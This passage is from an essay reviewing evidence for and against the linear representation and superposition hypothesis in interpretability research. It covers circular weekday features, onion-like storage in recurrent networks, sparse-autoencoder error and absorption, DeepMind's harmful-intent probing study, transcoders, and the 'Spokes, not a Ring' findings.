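Even an accurate reconstruction doesn't show that the underlying features were separate directions, because a large enough dictionary can reconstruct a circle by placing elements all around it.

### Circles and onions

The clearest evidence against the strong version came from two studies in 2024. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) grouped dictionary elements that pointed in similar directions in sparse autoencoders for the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. One group responded to the days of the week, and when the researchers plotted the activity reconstructed from this group, the seven days lay around a circle in calendar order. The months also lay in order around a circle, as did the years of the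 twentieth century in GPT-2.

A circle needs two dimensions, but so does a pair of one-dimensional features such as latitude and longitude. Engels and colleagues therefore call a feature irreducible only if no rotation splits it into two parts that vary independently or are never active together. The circle for the days of the week came close to meeting this condition.

They also checked whether the models use the circles. Given prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", Mistral 7B solved 31 of 49 weekday problems and 125 of 144 month problems, and Llama 3 8B solved 29 and 143. The researchers then moved the activity to another day's position on the circle,

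$$\Big(\cos\tfrac{2\pi k}{7},\; \sin\tfrac{2\pi k}{7}\Big) \quad \text{for day } k,$$

and replaced everything outside the circle with its average. In the early layers, this changed the answers almost as much as replacing the whole layer's activity with that from a prompt about the other day. GPT-2 has the circles as well, but solved only 8 and 10 of the problems, so finding a circle in a network doesn't show that the network can calculate with it.

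This refutes the claim that every feature is a single direction. Many researchers responded that the important claim had always been that the activity is a sum of a few features, each in its own flat subspace. Engels and colleagues agree that a circle in a plane is linear in that sense.

The second study is harder to reconcile with the theory. Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, trained small recurrent networks to read up to nine random symbols and then repeat them, which requires a network to hold the whole sequence in its units at once. The researchers first guessed that each position had its own subspace, so that swapping the subspace for position 3 would change only the third symbol. This failed in the smaller networks, so they tried subspaces for pairs of neighbouring symbols, which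 failed in the smallest ones. They then noticed that the networks' gates closed gradually as the sequence went on, and guessed that position was stored as scale.

The number 4.7 works in a similar way. It holds two digits, one in units and one in tenths. Subtracting 0.5 changes the second digit from 7 to 2, but both digits lie along the same direction. Csordás and colleagues call the networks' version an onion because each position is a layer at its own scale. The table gives the share of swaps that produced the right sequence.

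| What the swap assumes | 48 units | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A subspace for each position | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| A subspace for each neighbouring pair | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| A scale for each position | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

The networks with 48 and 64 units still repeated at least 95% of sequences perfectly, so they must have stored the symbols somehow. Csordás and colleagues found that the search for subspaces succeeded on small networks that did a similar task without feeding their own outputs back in. This counts against the obvious defence of the theory, that the search doesn't work on small networks.

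The strong version is false even in its flat-subspace form, at least for small recurrent networks. It is less clear how much this matters for language models. The larger networks did have a subspace for each position, which suggests that networks use linear codes when they have room. But superposition was meant to explain what networks do when they are short of room, and the smaller networks did something else. The swaps based on scale also worked on the largest networks, so two different descriptions passed on the same network, as several algorithms did in the tests on Boolean functions.

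### What the dictionaries leave out

If a layer's activity were nothing but a sum of a few directions, and the instrument worked, a large enough dictionary should rebuild it almost perfectly. In practice the error levels off. As the dictionary size $m$ grows, the error follows a curve of roughly the form

$$\text{error}(m) = E_0 + k\,m^{-\alpha},$$

with a floor $E_0$ above zero.

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied this leftover in Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3.1 models. A linear formula based on the original activity predicted about half of the error itself and usually most of the variation in its size. The predictable part shrank as dictionaries grew, so it probably contains features the dictionary has not learned. The unpredictable part hardly changed in the middle layers they examined most closely, even when the dictionary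 became many times larger. A new autoencoder trained only on that part rebuilt it worse and found elements that were harder to interpret. Choosing the active elements more carefully barely reduced the unpredictable part.

This is evidence against the easiest defence of the theory, that the dictionary is too small. The remainder could still come from random noise, curved features or a flaw that all sparse autoencoders share, and only curved features would count against the theory.

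Dictionaries are also unstable. When researchers train a larger one, an element for a general feature may split into several narrower ones, or it may survive but fail to activate in some cases it should cover, a problem called absorption. The loss function explains both. Suppose a network has separate directions for "animal" and "elephant", and both are active in a text about elephants. A dictionary with the two true directions incurs a penalty of $2\lambda$. If the "elephant" element instead points along the sum of the two, it can reconstruct the same activity alone, and the penalty is only $\lambda$. The "animal" element then stays inactive for elephants and detects only other animals. With enough spare elements, the dictionary can do this for every animal and drop the "animal" element altogether.

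In this example the theory is true of the network, but the instrument still gives the wrong features because its training rewards them. In *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, Sharkey therefore takes splitting and absorption as signs that sparsity is the wrong thing to optimise. But both would look much the same if networks had no fixed list of features to find.

### Google DeepMind's test

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reasoned that if sparse autoencoders find something close to a model's real concepts, they should make some practical task easier. They chose detecting whether a user means harm, and expected the autoencoders to do best on unfamiliar kinds of prompt. An ordinary probe can learn chance patterns in its training data, whereas a detector built from a few meaningful elements should respond only to signs of harmful intent.

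The researchers trained the detectors on activity from Gemma 2 9B as it processed 4,046 prompts, some with jailbreaks (text designed to trick a model into complying). The 3,850 prompts in the hardest test came from other sources and had new jailbreaks. Some looked harmful but weren't, such as a request to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters. The score is the probability that a detector ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so guessing would score 0.5.

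The ordinary linear probe scored 1.0 on prompts like those in training and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. The best single dictionary element couldn't fit the training data. Detectors that combined about 20 elements fit it and passed the test on familiar prompts, but they did distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones, where the team had expected them to have an advantage. Training the autoencoders further on conversations closed about half the gap. The autoencoder's reconstruction also lost information, since a probe trained on it instead of the original activity scored 0.04 to 0.05 lower on the unfamiliar prompts.

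This was a good test because the team committed to a prediction that could fail and compared the result with a strong alternative. But they suspected that the failure had a mixture of possible causes. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts in the model. The dictionary may have lacked the right elements or learned them badly, or it may have represented misleading clues as neatly as real ones.

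The probe's success is also evidence *for* linear representation, since some direction in the model's activity separates harmful from harmless prompts almost perfectly. The evidence is limited, however, because nobody tested whether the model uses that direction. Also, if features are directions, any weighted sum of them is a direction, so the probe may have found a useful combination of many concepts, none of which is "harmful intent".

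Other teams got similar results. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful* (2025) reports that autoencoders occasionally won on individual datasets but brought no consistent gain when added to a set of standard methods. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the same researchers describe being fooled several times by promising results that vanished once they found a better baseline. DeepMind's team moved most of its effort elsewhere but kept autoencoders as a tool. They had helped the team spot a flaw in its own data, in which only the harmless prompts contained questions.

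That exception is the basis of the best defence. Peng, Movva and colleagues argue in a 2026 position paper, *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, that sparse autoencoders mostly fail on tasks where people already know which concept they want, and mostly succeed on tasks where they don't. The distinction is sensible and fits DeepMind's experience. But it does little to defend the theory, because a tool can help people find good ideas without measuring a network's real units.

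### New instruments and a rival

One response was to change what the instrument imitates. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds a layer's activity, whereas a transcoder tries to reproduce what a layer *does*. If $F(x)$ is the output of one of the network's processing blocks for input $x$, training a transcoder $T$ minimises

$$\lVert F(x) - T(x) \rVert^2 + \lambda \times (\text{number of active elements}).$$

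Transcoders make it easier to trace how one feature leads to another, which is necessary for explaining a mechanism. But a transcoder still describes activity with a sparse dictionary, so training still favours letting the "elephant" feature absorb the "animal" feature. Transcoders revise the method of finding features without adding a claim about how networks store them. DeepMind's team expected transcoders to have much the same limits as autoencoders.

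Parameter decomposition, which Sharkey's team is developing, is a bigger change. If one component of the weights holds the fact that the sky is blue, deleting it shouldn't change how the network handles text that doesn't depend on that fact. Because a network has a fixed number of weights, while a dictionary can grow without limit, the method has less room to split a mechanism into ever finer pieces. It also has to account for every weight, and it should keep multi-dimensional features whole.

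These predictions are new, and the one about deletion is risky, but they had not been confirmed in large models when Sharkey set them out. By Lakatos's standard, this is theoretical but not empirical progress.

In 2025, Akarsh Kumar, Jeff Clune, Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley proposed a rival theory, the fractured entangled representation hypothesis. It holds that ordinary training tends to scatter one concept over several unconnected pieces of a network and tangle unrelated concepts together, leaving no tidy features to find. They compared small networks that each draw a single picture. Some had evolved on a website where visitors kept choosing the pictures they found interesting, and others learned to draw the same pictures by gradient descent. The two kinds of network drew practically identical pictures but differed internally. In an evolved network that drew a skull, changing one weight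 could open and close the mouth, while in its trained counterpart such changes mostly distorted the picture in meaningless ways.

The hypothesis may not describe language models, because these networks were tiny and learned one picture each, and learning from a huge variety of text may force a network to reuse its parts. The two theories can be tested against each other by removing a direction from a network. This should remove the concept everywhere if the concept is one direction, but only in some contexts if it is fractured. Feature splitting in dictionaries can't decide between the theories, since the loss function would produce the splits either way. DeepMind's probe is slight evidence against fracture, at least for harmful intent, because one direction worked on jailbreaks that weren't in its training data.

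### From a ring to seven spokes

The most direct repair was to let features have more than one dimension. Engels, Michaud and colleagues proposed that activity is a sum of irreducible features, each in its own small subspace:

$$x = \sum_i V_i\, f_i,$$

where $f_i$ is now a short list of numbers and the columns of $V_i$ span its subspace. Without some limit on the size of the subspaces, this would forbid nothing, because one could call the whole layer a single feature. The requirement that features be low-dimensional and irreducible gives it some content. It also led to a search. Of 1,000 groups of dictionary elements in GPT-2, an automatic score ranked the three known circles 9th, 15th and 28th. So the score does pick out such features, but the search turned up few others that anyone could interpret, and Engels and colleagues couldn't say whether they are rare or just hard to find.

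A stronger version treats the circle as a manifold, a continuous curve on which every point means something, so a point between Monday and Tuesday should stand for something between the two. Some evidence supports this. Engels and colleagues found that "very late on Monday" lay slightly towards Tuesday and "very early on Monday" slightly towards Sunday. In 2026, Wurgaft and co-workers moved a model's activity smoothly around the circle and found that its answers changed smoothly too.

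Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim tested the idea in *Spokes, not a Ring* (October 2026), mainly on Llama 3.1 8B. They pushed the activity around the ring in equal steps in layer 2, near the start of the network, and measured the effect near the end. The output barely changed while the activity was near a day's position on the ring, then changed quickly between days. They could reproduce the smooth change only by pushing close to the output, where little of the network remains to correct an odd value.

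They then looked for anything that might occupy the gaps. Time of day was the obvious candidate, so they gave the model sentences with 22 different hours on each of the seven days. 99.8% of the variation between hours lay outside the plane of the ring. Within the plane, the hour moved a day by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases like "very rainy" moved it about as far. In sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", pushing the activity halfway to the next day changed the hour the model predicted by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large push outside the plane changed the prediction by one to two hours.

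When a sentence left the day uncertain, as in "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the activity stayed in line with one of the two days and moved 21–27% closer to the centre as the odds became even. Uncertainty therefore also failed to produce a point between the days. In ordinary web text, the seven days formed separate clusters once Gupta and colleagues subtracted the shift that the preceding words caused in all seven together. Before the subtraction, the days appeared to be spread all over the plane, mostly because of this shift.

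The continuous version had thus made a new prediction, which failed in that version's best-known example. Gupta and colleagues are cautious about how much this result shows. The days of the week are discrete to begin with, so they may be the worst place to look for a continuum. Part of the clicking pattern also came from the model's tendency to output the names of the days, though some of the pattern remained when they removed that influence. Researchers also don't yet fully understand why networks are less sensitive in some regions than in others.

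The result makes the weekdays fit the original theory somewhat better. Seven spokes on which distance from the centre reflects confidence look rather like seven features, each with its own direction and strength, that can share two dimensions because only one is normally active. But the original theory doesn't explain why they do share them. Neighbouring directions overlap by about 0.6 in this plane, which is a lot of interference for a layer with thousands of dimensions. Gupta and colleagues cite recent work that traces such circles to correlations in the training data. If that is right, one could predict from text statistics alone which other concepts will form circles. The next test of the manifold theory should use a concept that really is continuous, and Gupta and colleagues suggest colour.
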